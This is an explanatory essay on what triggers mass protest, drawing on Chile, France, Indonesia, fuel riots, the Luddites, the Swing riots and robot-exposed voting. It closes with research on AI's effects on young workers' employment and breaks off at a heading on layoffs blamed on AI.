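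The government's response explains more of the timing. After violent clashes between students and police, it closed some metro stations. The closures set off a widespread backlash. Students and other passengers seized more stations, and the government then shut the whole network. Closing the metro disrupted many more lives than the 4% fare rise, and it stranded commuters on the streets at the same time. On October 18, people across the city banged pots, built barricades and set fires.

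President Sebastián Piñera declared a state of emergency early the next morning and sent in the army. It was the first emergency with a curfew since 1987, under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. "We are at war against a powerful enemy," Piñera said. DW's *Chile declares state of emergency amid student riots* (2019) reports that he also suspended the fare rise that day. But the march of more than a million people took place six days later, when the fare was no longer the issue. From October to December, more than 3,000 civilians suffered injuries, 405 of them to the eyes from rubber bullets.

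*No water in the oasis*, by the sociologist Nicolás Somma and colleagues, argues that brutal policing and government mismanagement deepened the crisis once it had begun. The order of events supports this, since the largest crowds came after the curfew and after the government backed down on the fare increase. But it is hard to be sure, because the protest was already growing when the stations closed.

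### France: a tax that nobody had paid yet

*Les gilets jaunes* (2018), by the French polling company Ifop, shows that the price of fuel in France rose 36% before the yellow vest protests began, from €1.16 a liter in June 2017 to €1.58 in early November 2018. The government planned to add a further 6.5 cents of tax to a liter of diesel and 2.9 cents to a liter of gasoline on January 1, 2019. The protesters were therefore reacting to a threatened loss that was small compared with the price increase they had already absorbed.

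Boyer, Delemotte and colleagues (2020) describe how the protest formed in *The origins of the gilets jaunes movement*. On May 29, 2018, Priscillia Ludosky, a motorist, started an online petition for lower fuel prices. It eventually gathered more than a million signatures, according to the French research group Chaire EPPP (2022). On October 10, two other motorists called on Facebook for a national blockade. Two weeks later, organizers adopted the high-visibility vest that French drivers must carry in their cars. By the evening of November 16, a website listed 788 planned blockades, many of them at roundabouts. About 300,000 people took part the next day, by the Interior Ministry's count. Parties and unions had done little to organize the protest and were slow to join.

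Boyer and colleagues then asked where mobilization was strongest. They measured it by the number of planned blockades and local Facebook group members per square kilometer, and compared these with voting, income, commuting distance and other local characteristics. Neither unemployment nor the share of diesel vehicles had a clear effect once they controlled for the other characteristics, even though diesel drivers faced the larger tax rise. Wage inequality and long commutes were associated with more Facebook group members, but not with more planned blockades.

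The most consistent predictor was exposure to a different policy, the government's July 1, 2018 cut in the speed limit on secondary roads from 90 to 80 kilometers per hour. French departments with one standard deviation more of these roads per square kilometer had about 0.3 of a standard deviation more Facebook members, and employment zones, which are smaller, had about 0.13 more planned blockades. Boyer and colleagues conclude that the speed limit had created a latent potential for protest, which the fuel tax then released.

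This is about as close as anyone has come to mapping accumulated grievance, but not all of the results hold when the researchers measure mobilization per inhabitant instead of per square kilometer, and road density varies between places for many reasons. Counts of events also vary a great deal between sources. *Les déterminants locaux du mécontentement*, from the Conseil d'analyse économique, a body that advises the French government, compared two lists of yellow vest events and found a correlation of only 0.33 between them.

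The speed limit had drawn only a few thousand motorcyclists and drivers to protests in January 2018, and there were scattered rallies against it in July. Other protests during Emmanuel Macron's presidency, against changes to the wealth tax, labor law, the railways and university admissions, had drawn up to several hundred thousand people without merging into a general revolt. Much of the same discontent was presumably there each time. Perhaps the fuel tax became a trigger because it affected drivers of every political persuasion, and because anyone could join the protests at the nearest roundabout.

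The state's response played a smaller part in starting the protest than it did in Chile. The prime minister suspended the tax rise on December 4, three days after the worst violence in Paris, and the government soon dropped it. On December 10 Macron announced a €10 billion package. Injuries from police weapons gave later marchers a new complaint, but turnout never exceeded that of the first Saturday. In France, as in Chile, withdrawing the trigger didn't end the protest, and the yellow vests were still protesting in the spring.

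### Indonesia: an allowance and a death

Indonesia had two triggers within four days. From late 2024, members of parliament received a housing allowance of 50 million rupiah a month, about US$3,000 and nearly ten times the minimum wage in Jakarta. The public took little notice until August 2025, when the payments became a national scandal. Paying the allowance to all 580 members cost about 1,200 rupiah a year per Indonesian, or seven US cents. As in Santiago, the amount each person stood to lose was too small to explain the anger.

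The security consultancy S-RM (2025) names the perceived indifference of elected officials as the core political grievance in that year's youth protests, including Indonesia's. Young people also faced high living costs and struggled to find good jobs. Indonesian students had already marched against budget cuts in February under the slogan "Dark Indonesia."

On August 25, thousands of people protested outside parliament in Jakarta, and police fired tear gas. During another protest on the evening of August 28, an armored police vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a 21-year-old motorcycle delivery rider. Video of his death spread within hours, and large convoys of riders attended his funeral the next day. Protests then broke out in cities across the country. Most people marched peacefully, but some crowds burned regional parliament buildings and looted politicians' homes. About ten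 people died in all, at least three of them in a fire at a council building in Makassar. On August 31, President Prabowo Subianto announced that lawmakers would lose the allowance.

Here the state's response to the first protest directly produced the second trigger. The allowance had angered people who followed politics. Kurniawan's death also brought in delivery riders, who work in the streets, know one another and can assemble quickly. In the threshold model, his death probably lowered many people's thresholds at once and added a large group of early joiners.

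### How often does a price rise set off a riot?

Studying only uprisings introduces selection bias, because the researcher will find a trigger every time. If ten fare rises that led to mass protest were all sudden, the researcher still needs to check how many sudden fare rises did not lead to protest. American police, for example, shoot and kill roughly 1,000 people a year, and only a handful of those deaths have set off protests in many cities.

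A study of fuel prices comes closest to solving this problem because it includes years without riots. In *An exploration of the association between fuel subsidies and fuel riots*, McCulloch, Natalini and colleagues (2022) searched English-language news for riots between 2005 and 2018 in which fuel prices, subsidies or shortages were among the motives. They covered 217 countries and territories and counted only events that involved violence. They found fuel riots in 41 countries and in 59 of 3,011 country-years (about 2%).

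They then matched the riots with monthly fuel prices, and compared each country with itself over time, so that permanent differences between countries could not drive the result. Leaving out the controls, the relationship they estimated was

- change in the log odds of a fuel riot = 2.109 × monthly growth in the domestic fuel price

A price rise that is 10 percentage points larger therefore multiplies the odds of a riot by about 1.23. The price people paid mattered, but the world price had no clear effect of its own.

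Fuel riots are rare, though. In the 41 countries that had any, one occurred in a little under 1% of months. If the same relationship holds for very large increases, a sudden doubling of the price would raise that chance to about 7%, so even then a riot would be unlikely. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since the search missed riots that weren't reported in English. Peaceful protests are surely more common than riots.

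McCulloch and colleagues also found a reason some countries get such large fuel price rises. Many governments fix the price of fuel and subsidize the difference from the market price until they can no longer afford it. The average price change was 0.7% where prices moved often and 17.3% where the government held the price still more than 80% of the time. People in the second group of countries get long periods of stable prices and then a sudden large rise, which they can easily blame on the government.

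The evidence that subsidies lead to riots is weaker. Countries with larger subsidies did have more fuel riots the following year, but this result comes from 228 observations and is significant only at the 10% level. Riots were less likely where civil society was freer, but this pattern appears only in the yearly data, not the monthly data. Economic growth had no clear effect on fuel riots, and subsidies did not predict riots over other issues. This counts somewhat against the idea that fuel prices are merely a pretext for general economic discontent, although national growth is a crude measure of how people feel.

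### Price rises that passed quietly

Santiago had seen no second uprising by the end of 2025, although the peak metro fare had reached 870 pesos, 40 more than the fare that set off the protests. The government froze fares for almost four years after the uprising. In August 2023 it raised the peak fare from 800 to 810 pesos but kept fares frozen for students and older people, according to Diario Financiero's *Gobierno inicia el descongelamiento de tarifa en transportes* (2023). Diario Oficial's *Resuelve lo que indica* (2026) records a further increase of 25 pesos in February 2026, which the same kind of expert panel had ordered.

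The comparison is imperfect because inflation had made 870 pesos worth less than 830 pesos had been in 2019, and Chileans had meanwhile been through a pandemic and two failed attempts to write a new constitution. But the increases were just as visible as the one in 2019, and passengers could blame the same institutions for them. Unlike in 2019, no minister told people to get up earlier, and there was no campaign of mass fare evasion for the police to meet with force. With so few cases, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most.

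The war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on February 28, 2026, created many more potential triggers. Within about three weeks, gasoline prices had risen in 106 countries, with the largest increase, 54%, in the Philippines, according to Databoks' *Three Weeks of War in the Middle East* (2026). In *Economic shockwaves Iran war fuel protests across South Asia*, ACLED, which records political violence and protest, counted more than 1,200 demonstrations in the region over the war's economic effects. The daily average there rose from three before the war to 15.

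By June, protests had also broken out in countries including Kenya, Indonesia and Bolivia, and BNN Bloomberg's *Falling energy prices won't defuse rising risk of civil unrest* (2026) reports that one consultancy's index of global unrest had reached a six-year high. Still, 15 demonstrations a day among nearly two billion people is far from a cascade. A shock can make ordinary protests several times more common even when very few of them grow into anything like Chile's.

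### What do triggers usually look like?

The *Global Protest Tracker*, run by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, lists significant antigovernment protests since 2017 with a trigger for each. In September 2026 it listed more than 107 such protests from the previous twelve months, in more than 57 countries. The most common triggers vary from year to year. Carnegie Endowment's *Election-Related Protests Surged in 2024* (2024) reports that elections stood out among the causes of more than 160 protests that year, when unusually many countries voted. In 2025, corruption fueled a sizable portion of protests, and the other two main triggers were antidemocratic overreach and economic hardship (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

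Of the 17 protests in the entries for Argentina, ten followed a decision, proposal or negotiation by the government, such as a pension veto or an austerity plan. Two followed action by courts or prosecutors, two were about violence against women, and two marked calendar dates. The last followed a speech in which President Javier Milei attacked feminism and "woke" culture. Argentina has an unusually strong tradition of protest, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. Accidents can also become triggers if people blame them on official negligence. The collapse of a railway station canopy in Novi Sad sparked the largest demonstrations in Serbia's history, according to *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026* (Mantoiu, 2026).

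The tracker's list can't show what makes an event a trigger, because it leaves out the vetoes, speeches and accidents that nobody protested. Some of the listed triggers aren't events. The one recorded for a 2022 protest in Albania, "Increasing costs and rising poverty," is a standing grievance. The tracker also covers only antigovernment protests, so it would tend to miss a protest aimed at an employer.

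### Would an AI layoff have the same features?

Five features recur in these cases. The triggers tended to be sudden, visible, felt by many people at once, attributable to a named decision-maker, and seen as a sign of contempt. Only suddenness has much comparative evidence behind it, from the fuel study. The evidence for the other four comes mainly from protests that grew, so they are better treated as things to look for than as conditions that reliably produce unrest.

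| Feature | Santiago fare rise | French fuel tax | Indonesian allowance | Layoff attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Partly, after a long climb in prices | The scandal was, the payments weren't | Yes, unless the firm just stops hiring |
| Visible | Yes | Yes | Yes, once publicized | Only if the employer mentions AI |
| Felt by many at once | Yes, but not by the students who led | Yes, in prospect | Hardly, in money terms | No, mostly by one firm's staff |
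| Named decision-maker | Expert panel and government | President and government | Parliament | Chief executive |
| Read as contempt | Yes, after the minister's remark | By many protesters | Yes | Depends how the firm behaves |

The biggest difference is the number of people affected. A fare rise affects every passenger on the same morning, whereas a layoff affects the staff of one company. In *U.S. AI-labor protests could eventually resemble the French Yellow-Vest protests*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, notes that AI has no obvious equivalent of the fuel tax's immediate cost. But he suspects that if enough people lose jobs, something like a layoff announcement will eventually trigger protests.

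That is possible, but Weinberg seems to go too far in also suggesting that any event could trigger unrest once discontent reaches a critical mass. France had plenty of discontent and many potential triggers in 2017 and 2018, but most of those triggers led only to limited protests. On the other hand, the number of people who lose money may matter less than it appears to. Chilean students protested against a fare they didn't pay, and Indonesians against an allowance that cost them almost nothing. Workers elsewhere could react to a layoff in the same way if they took it as a sign that their own employers would do the same.

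An AI layoff has a named decision-maker, but it is usually a private company, and a government cannot easily cancel a company's layoffs. Protesters therefore have less reason to fill a capital city than they did when Piñera could suspend a fare rise overnight or the French government could drop a tax. Blame may also spread among the employer, the AI developer, investors and competitors. If a government replaced its own staff with AI, or used it to cut people's benefits, that would fit the pattern of past triggers much better.

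Of these features, contempt is the easiest for an employer to show by accident. A company might announce record profits on the same day as layoffs, or ask workers to train the system that will replace them. An executive who cheerfully advises them to learn new skills could sound much like Fontaine telling commuters to get up earlier.

Even then, the protest would probably start small, perhaps with a few hundred people outside an office. In Chile and Indonesia, the largest crowds came out after the authorities closed the metro, imposed a curfew or killed a bystander. If the police injured someone at a protest over AI, many of those who joined the next day might come because of the injury.

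## Has labor-saving machinery caused unrest before?

The crowds in Santiago, in Jakarta and at the French roundabouts were protesting about prices, taxes and politicians, and few of them had lost work to a machine. The best evidence on whether machines cause unrest comes from early nineteenth-century England, where workers attacked equipment that threatened their livelihoods. One wave of attacks, the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, left records detailed enough for economists to compare thousands of villages. By contrast, robots and computers have displaced many workers since the 1980s, and this seems to have changed how people vote, but it has led to very little rioting.

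### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816. Many were skilled stocking knitters, woolen cloth finishers or handloom weavers, and they feared that employers would use machinery to replace them or undercut their pay. They had few lawful ways to object, because hardly any could vote and the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned trade unions. In 1812 the stocking knitters asked Parliament to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. That year Parliament also made breaking stocking frames punishable by death.

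Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) report in *Political machinery* that the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War against Napoleon in 1808. In their view, the Luddites achieved nothing beyond provoking this response. But the workers' fears were reasonable. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, while real wages rose by only 14% and working hours by about 20%. Hand-loom weavers' earnings fell to bare subsistence as power looms spread. The early factory machines were simple enough for children to run, and by the 1830s children made up about half of the textile workforce.

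It is hard to say how much of the Luddite unrest machines caused, because food was also expensive and war had disrupted trade. The Swing riots are a much better test of whether machines cause unrest.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Threshing is the work of separating grain from its husks. English farm laborers did it by hand in the winter, when there was little other work, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Horse-powered machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. Early models were expensive and unreliable, so farmers adopted them slowly at first and faster after 1810.

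The riots began at Elham, in Kent, on August 24, 1830. About 3,000 incidents followed in 45 counties over the next months. Laborers burned barns, demanded higher wages, attacked the officials who ran poor relief, and sent farmers threatening letters signed with the made-up name "Captain Swing." By the end of the year they had attacked 514 threshing machines.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to measure how much the machines contributed to the riots. Nobody had kept a list of the machines, so the researchers searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the words "threshing machine." They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers naming their customers. They added machines mentioned in surveys of agriculture, then matched the results with records of riots in 9,674 English parishes (small local districts).

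Riots occurred in 13.6% of the parishes where Voth and Caprettini found no machine and in 26.1% of those where they found at least one. Each recorded machine was associated with an extra 0.35 to 0.39 riots, a large increase given that the average parish had 0.31. Their working paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised 2019) adds that parishes with more machines also had more unrest of other kinds. The machines therefore seem to have added to general discontent as well as giving rioters a target.

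Laborers also had less winter work where machines had spread. Unemployment data from 1834, available for nearly 600 parishes, show no difference in summer. From summer to winter, unemployment rose by about 5.5 percentage points on average and by about 7.6 points where there were machines. (The published article describes these two figures as winter unemployment rates, but its own summary table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8%. The working paper presents them as the gap between the seasons, which makes more sense.)

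### What the soil adds

None of this proves that machines caused riots, because some other local condition might have encouraged both machine use and rioting. Farmers might also have avoided buying machines where they feared their workers, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a factor that made machines more common in some parishes but was unrelated to the laborers' anger.

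Researchers used soil type to test whether threshing machines caused unrest. Early machines were worth buying only for wheat, which grew poorly on England's heavy clay because the clay held water. Parishes with more clay therefore grew less wheat and bought fewer machines. Economists call a variable like this an instrument. It works a little like a lottery, because no farmer or laborer in 1830 had any say over where the clay was.

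The straight lines that Caprettini and Voth fitted to their data imply roughly the following averages.

| | Parish with no heavy soil | Parish with only heavy soil | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded machines | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Riots | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

If soil affected riots only through machines, then the difference in machines between areas with different soil explains the whole difference in riots. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives between five and six riots per machine. With controls for population, location and other characteristics, the estimate is 6.4 to 6.6, more than sixteen times the estimate from a simple comparison of machines and riots.

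That number can't be the average effect of a recorded machine. Caprettini and Voth recorded about 600 machines, and at 6.4 riots each these would have caused about 3,800 riots, more than took place. They offer several reasons for the large estimate. The soil comparison removes the bias from farmers who were too frightened to buy a machine. It also reflects the effect in parishes where farmers bought machines because the land was good for wheat. These parishes employed many people at harvest, so a machine there took winter work from more laborers than one elsewhere.

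The most important reason may be that the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of those parishes. If there were about nine machines for each one recorded, 6.4 riots per recorded machine comes to about 0.7 per actual machine. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the newspapers missed machines equally often on every kind of soil.

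The method would fail if clay affected riots in some way that didn't involve machines. For example, wheat farms might have needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, leaving their laborers desperate by December even without machines. Caprettini and Voth checked for such differences. Parishes with more clay were similar to others in poor relief, population density, the share of workers in farming and the share of land under cereals. They also had about as much unrest before 1830, although this check relies on only 679 incidents over seven decades. According to the working paper, soil's direct effect would have to make up about three-quarters of its total effect on riots before the result lost statistical significance. It therefore seems very likely that threshing machines caused many of the riots, though the number of riots per machine is highly uncertain.

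### Where machines mattered most

The effect of a machine depended on what else laborers could do for a living. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centers. In the nearer half, each machine was associated with about a third as many additional riots as in the farther half. They explain this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice." People who can leave a bad situation have less need to protest about it, and laborers near a growing industrial town could move there.

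Enclosure had the opposite effect. Over the previous decades, landowners had turned much of England's common land into private property, and many laborers had lost the place where they kept a cow or a few sheep. The link between machines and riots was markedly stronger where more land had been enclosed, presumably because laborers there had little besides wages to live on.

These two results are less secure than the main one. Within each half of the parishes, the soil predicted machines too weakly, so Caprettini and Voth had to use simple comparisons. Parishes close to industrial towns surely differed from remote ones in other ways.

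### Why 1830, and how the riots spread

Threshing machines had been spreading quickly for about twenty years before the riots, so their arrival can't explain why laborers rose in 1830 and not in 1820 or 1825. The harvest of 1829 had failed, the spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet, and laborers faced another hard winter. News of that July's revolution in France may also have encouraged them. Historians often mention the Belgian revolution, but it began a day after the riot at Elham, so it can at most have contributed to unrest that had already started. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. He said that someone will always throw a match but "the forest has to be dry," and in his comparison the machines helped to dry it.

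The riots then spread from parish to parish. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2021) tracked 10,335 parishes over 40 weeks and compared each parish with itself from week to week. Poverty, soil and machines hardly changed in that time, so the comparison could separate the influence of nearby riots from that of local conditions. On average, one more riot within 10 kilometers raised a parish's expected number of riots the next week by more than half.

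In the busiest weeks of the autumn, each riot led on average to about 1.7 more in the surrounding parishes a week later. Like an epidemic, the unrest grew explosively as long as each riot produced more than one other. This is the kind of cascade that threshold models describe, but it spread among villages across a country rather than among individuals.

News of the riots seems to have traveled mainly by word of mouth. Parishes near a fair had more riots the week after it, but mostly if there had already been riots close to the fair. Being near a stagecoach stop or a town with a newspaper had no detectable effect on how easily riots spread. Riots spread more readily into parishes that had sent petitions to Parliament, which Aidt and colleagues take as a sign that local activists helped organize the riots.

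Arrests reduced rioting the following week in the parish where they happened but not in neighboring parishes, which casts some doubt on the popular view that news of lenient punishment spread the riots. A court gave the first machine-breakers only four days in prison, when it could have sent them to a penal colony for seven years, and the historian Carl Griffin argues that this leniency encouraged others. It may have done so in that one well-known case, but if news of lenient treatment had driven the riots generally, arrests in one village should also have reduced rioting in the next.

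Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, found that cereal-growing parishes tended to riot even if there had been no riots nearby. Parishes with many craftsmen, professionals and petitions had more riots only when there was already unrest nearby. It looks as though hardship started the riots and local leaders helped to spread them, which partly supports both sides of the old debate over whether grievance or organization explains unrest. Enclosure by itself had no clear link with riots, but it made a parish more likely to riot when its neighbors did.

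Aidt and Leon-Ablan estimate that a change in local conditions that caused one extra riot would lead to about three more elsewhere. This spread may be another reason the soil-based estimate is large. Good wheat land tends to lie next to other good wheat land, so machines in neighboring parishes could have led to riots in a parish.

The riots had largely ended by February 1831. Each parish had only so many machines and barns to attack, and spring brought farm work. A new government had also taken office in November and arrested about 2,000 people within a month. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, although the authorities commuted most of them.

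### Did breaking machines work?

The Swing rioters may have slowed the spread of machinery, which the Luddites failed to do. The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought that threshing machines never returned on the old scale. Voth and Caprettini tested this in their working paper by counting threshing and mowing machines in newspaper advertisements from eight years between 1832 and 1853. A parish 32 kilometers from a riot, the average distance, adopted 42% more of these machines than a parish that had riots. It also had a third more inventors who registered patents in the ten years after the riots.

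The published article leaves these results out, and they are weaker than the results on the causes of the riots. Unlike those results, they don't use an instrumental variable, so the places that rioted may have differed from the others in ways that also affected later investment. Farmers selling up in a district with a history of arson might also have avoided advertising that they owned a threshing machine, in which case the count would exaggerate the decline. Still, it is plausible that a farmer who had seen a neighbor's barn burn would hesitate to buy a threshing machine.

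Many farmers also agreed to pay laborers a minimum wage, at least for a while. Broadstreet's *The Diffusion of Social Unrest* describes research finding that the riots pressured Parliament to pass the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the right to vote. Most farm laborers still could not vote until 1884.

### Robots and votes

Nothing like the Swing riots has followed the spread of industrial robots, so researchers have looked for a reaction in elections. Frey and colleagues studied the 2016 US presidential election across 722 local labor markets. Nobody counts robots town by town, so they estimated each area's exposure from its industries:

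- exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (industry's share of local jobs in 2011 × national rise in that industry's robots per thousand workers, 2011 to 2015)

Donald Trump improved more on the vote of the previous Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, in areas more exposed to robots. This held after Frey and colleagues controlled for offshoring, trade, manufacturing jobs and population characteristics. They also used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument for American exposure, since local American politics could hardly have affected adoption abroad.

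They then calculated how the 2016 election would have turned out with fewer robots. Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018) reports that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had been 10% lower. If robots had barely increased before the election, she would also have won Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, by 278 electoral votes to 260. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have changed the result. The calculation also assumes that nothing else about the economy would have been different without the robots.

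Exposure to robots is hard to distinguish from exposure to the car industry. In *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, a review of research on technology and political behavior, Gallego and Kurer (2022) point out that carmakers use more than 70% of the robots in the data most of these studies use. Car plants tend to cluster in a few regions, and their workers have strong unions in many countries. Workers in other industries may therefore respond differently to automation.

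A different problem is that automation harms some people and helps others in the same town. To address this, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, measured individuals' exposure to automation in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job can be a misleading guide to exposure, because someone stacking shelves today might have had a factory job if robots had not arrived. They therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have had in the labor market before automation. They then combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

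People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. The link remained after Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and globalization. An earlier version of the work, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig's *We Were The Robots* (2019), found that more exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

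Gallego and Kurer report that many other studies also find that workers in jobs at risk of automation vote against the political establishment. These protest voters are mostly people who feel threatened but still have something to lose. In Germany, Britain and Switzerland, workers who kept jobs at high risk of automation were particularly likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those who became unemployed tended not to vote. This matches the survey evidence on protest, in which worsening prospects rather than long-standing disadvantage mobilized people.

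### Why votes more than riots?

The vote is one obvious explanation, and it must matter to some extent. A farm laborer in 1830 had no say in who governed him, whereas an autoworker in Michigan could protest by voting in 2016 at no personal risk. But people who can vote still riot, as some Chileans and French did when they burned barricades in 2018 and 2019. People may also stop seeing the vote as an outlet if they think politicians ignore them, and Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots made people more likely to think this.

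Voth argues that unrest becomes much more likely if the welfare state doesn't support the people who lose out. Governments today can afford more support than those of 1830. Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition has ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to succeed, so in principle they create the wealth to pay for redistribution. But England already had poor relief in 1830, and some rioters attacked the people who ran it. In recent decades, more generous benefits have not made exposed workers less likely to vote for populists, according to the one careful international comparison that Gallego and Kurer found. That study looked at voting, not riots, so welfare may still prevent violence without reducing anger.

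A third possibility is that change is now more gradual, but the number of people affected seems a better explanation. Caprettini and Voth contrast the sudden loss of winter work in the 1820s with the slow disappearance of jobs such as telephone operator. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because farmers took more than forty years to adopt threshing machines as widely as they had by 1830, and Frey and colleagues note that American employers have shed most routine jobs in bursts, during recessions. As for the number of people affected, farm laborers were the largest group of workers in most English counties, and threshing was their main source of winter income, whereas American firms had only about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015.

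The explanation with the most direct support is that displaced workers could find other jobs. Even during the Swing riots, machines caused less rioting near manufacturing towns. In Germany, new service jobs have fully offset the factory jobs lost to robots. Existing workers mostly stayed employed, though on lower pay, while firms hired fewer young people. Gallego and Kurer also stress that technology has created more winners than losers, and that the winners tend to support the status quo. But new jobs can't be the whole explanation, because Americans did not riot over robots either, even though robots reduced both employment and wages in the United States and about six in ten of the workers they displaced left the labor force.

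Much of the remaining difference may come from how easily workers can tell what to blame. A laborer in 1830 knew which farmer owned the threshing machine and which barn it was in. A factory worker today may lose a job at a firm that has no robots. In France and Spain, firms that bought robots took on more workers, while their competitors shrank. A worker who loses a job this way has no machine to break and may never learn that a robot was involved.

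Gallego and Kurer think that many people blame trade and immigration for the decline in middle-income jobs, even though most economists consider technology a more important cause. People resent foreigners more easily than software, and politicians can offer tariffs and border controls as a remedy. In one experiment, people became more supportive of trade protection after hearing about workers who had lost their jobs to new technology. The decline of unions may also have mattered, since a union can tell its members who is responsible and what to demand. PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* reports that Anelli and colleagues have been collecting data on union membership to test its role.

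Probably not everyone who loses work to machines blames something else. In a 2014 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 35% of jobless Americans of prime working age said one reason they were not working was that technology had replaced jobs, and 32% mentioned jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines. Many people evidently held technology responsible without having a particular employer or machine to protest against.

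## What grievances is AI automation creating, and who holds them?

The spread of robots changed how some people voted but led very few of them to protest. Whether AI has a stronger effect will depend partly on who loses work to it and whom they blame. As of late 2026, AI had not caused widespread job losses in the United States, but young people were finding less work in the occupations most exposed to it, meaning those with many tasks that AI can do or help with. Far more workers expected to lose a job to AI than said they had already lost one.

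### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month in ADP's records and sorts their occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group.

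Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed occupations. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had grown equally in both, the exposed occupations would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022, but they had 89:

- shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, and little of it from people leaving or losing jobs they already had. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to support their own work.

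A 19% shortfall doesn't mean that AI put a fifth of these young people out of work, because people moving from exposed occupations to others also widen the gap. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed occupations and 1,000 in others. If employers cut 100 exposed jobs and all 100 people find work in the other group, the totals become 900 and 1,100. That is an 18% shortfall, even though nobody is unemployed. Moves like this could explain much of the real shortfall, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2% lower than in November 2022. Employment had grown in every older age group, though, so young workers did fall behind.

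### Why economists disagree

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same trouble in a government household survey and didn't find it. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year because a new class is looking for work. They therefore compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment had not spiked, and it had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree.

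The unemployment rate could miss graduates who had given up looking for work. Including those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but 2026 still didn't stand out from other years.

Both results could be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from the payroll count of young programmers, but the household survey counts her as employed. She may still have a grievance, because she expected a different career. Unemployment figures would therefore miss many people whose expectations AI has disappointed.

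The harder dispute is over whether AI caused the payroll gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. They caution that exposed and less exposed occupations were already following somewhat different paths before ChatGPT. The gap also shrinks when they control for how much education each occupation requires, which could mean that graduates' employment is weakening for some other reason, or that AI mainly affects the kind of knowledge people learn at college. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the same research, adds that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

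Higher interest rates are the most common rival explanation, since they discourage hiring. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains even without technology firms and computer occupations in the data. Interest rates also can't easily explain why the number of young workers fell most in occupations where AI does the tasks itself. AI therefore seems likely to have caused some of the gap, though nobody knows how much.

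Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market* attributes the general slowdown in American job growth since the second half of 2025 to tariff uncertainty and lower immigration. AI could still be harming a narrower group. According to the Miami Herald, the bank's research found about 450,000 fewer openings than in 2019 in the office jobs that AI could most easily replace, and about 300,000 more in health care, food preparation and maintenance. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, finds a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and judges the effect on total unemployment to be slight.

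Two European studies found a similar pattern. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, reports that employment fell among career starters in exposed occupations while total employment stayed stable. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Contract terminations had fallen too, so people with jobs were keeping them while job seekers found it harder to get hired.

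### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

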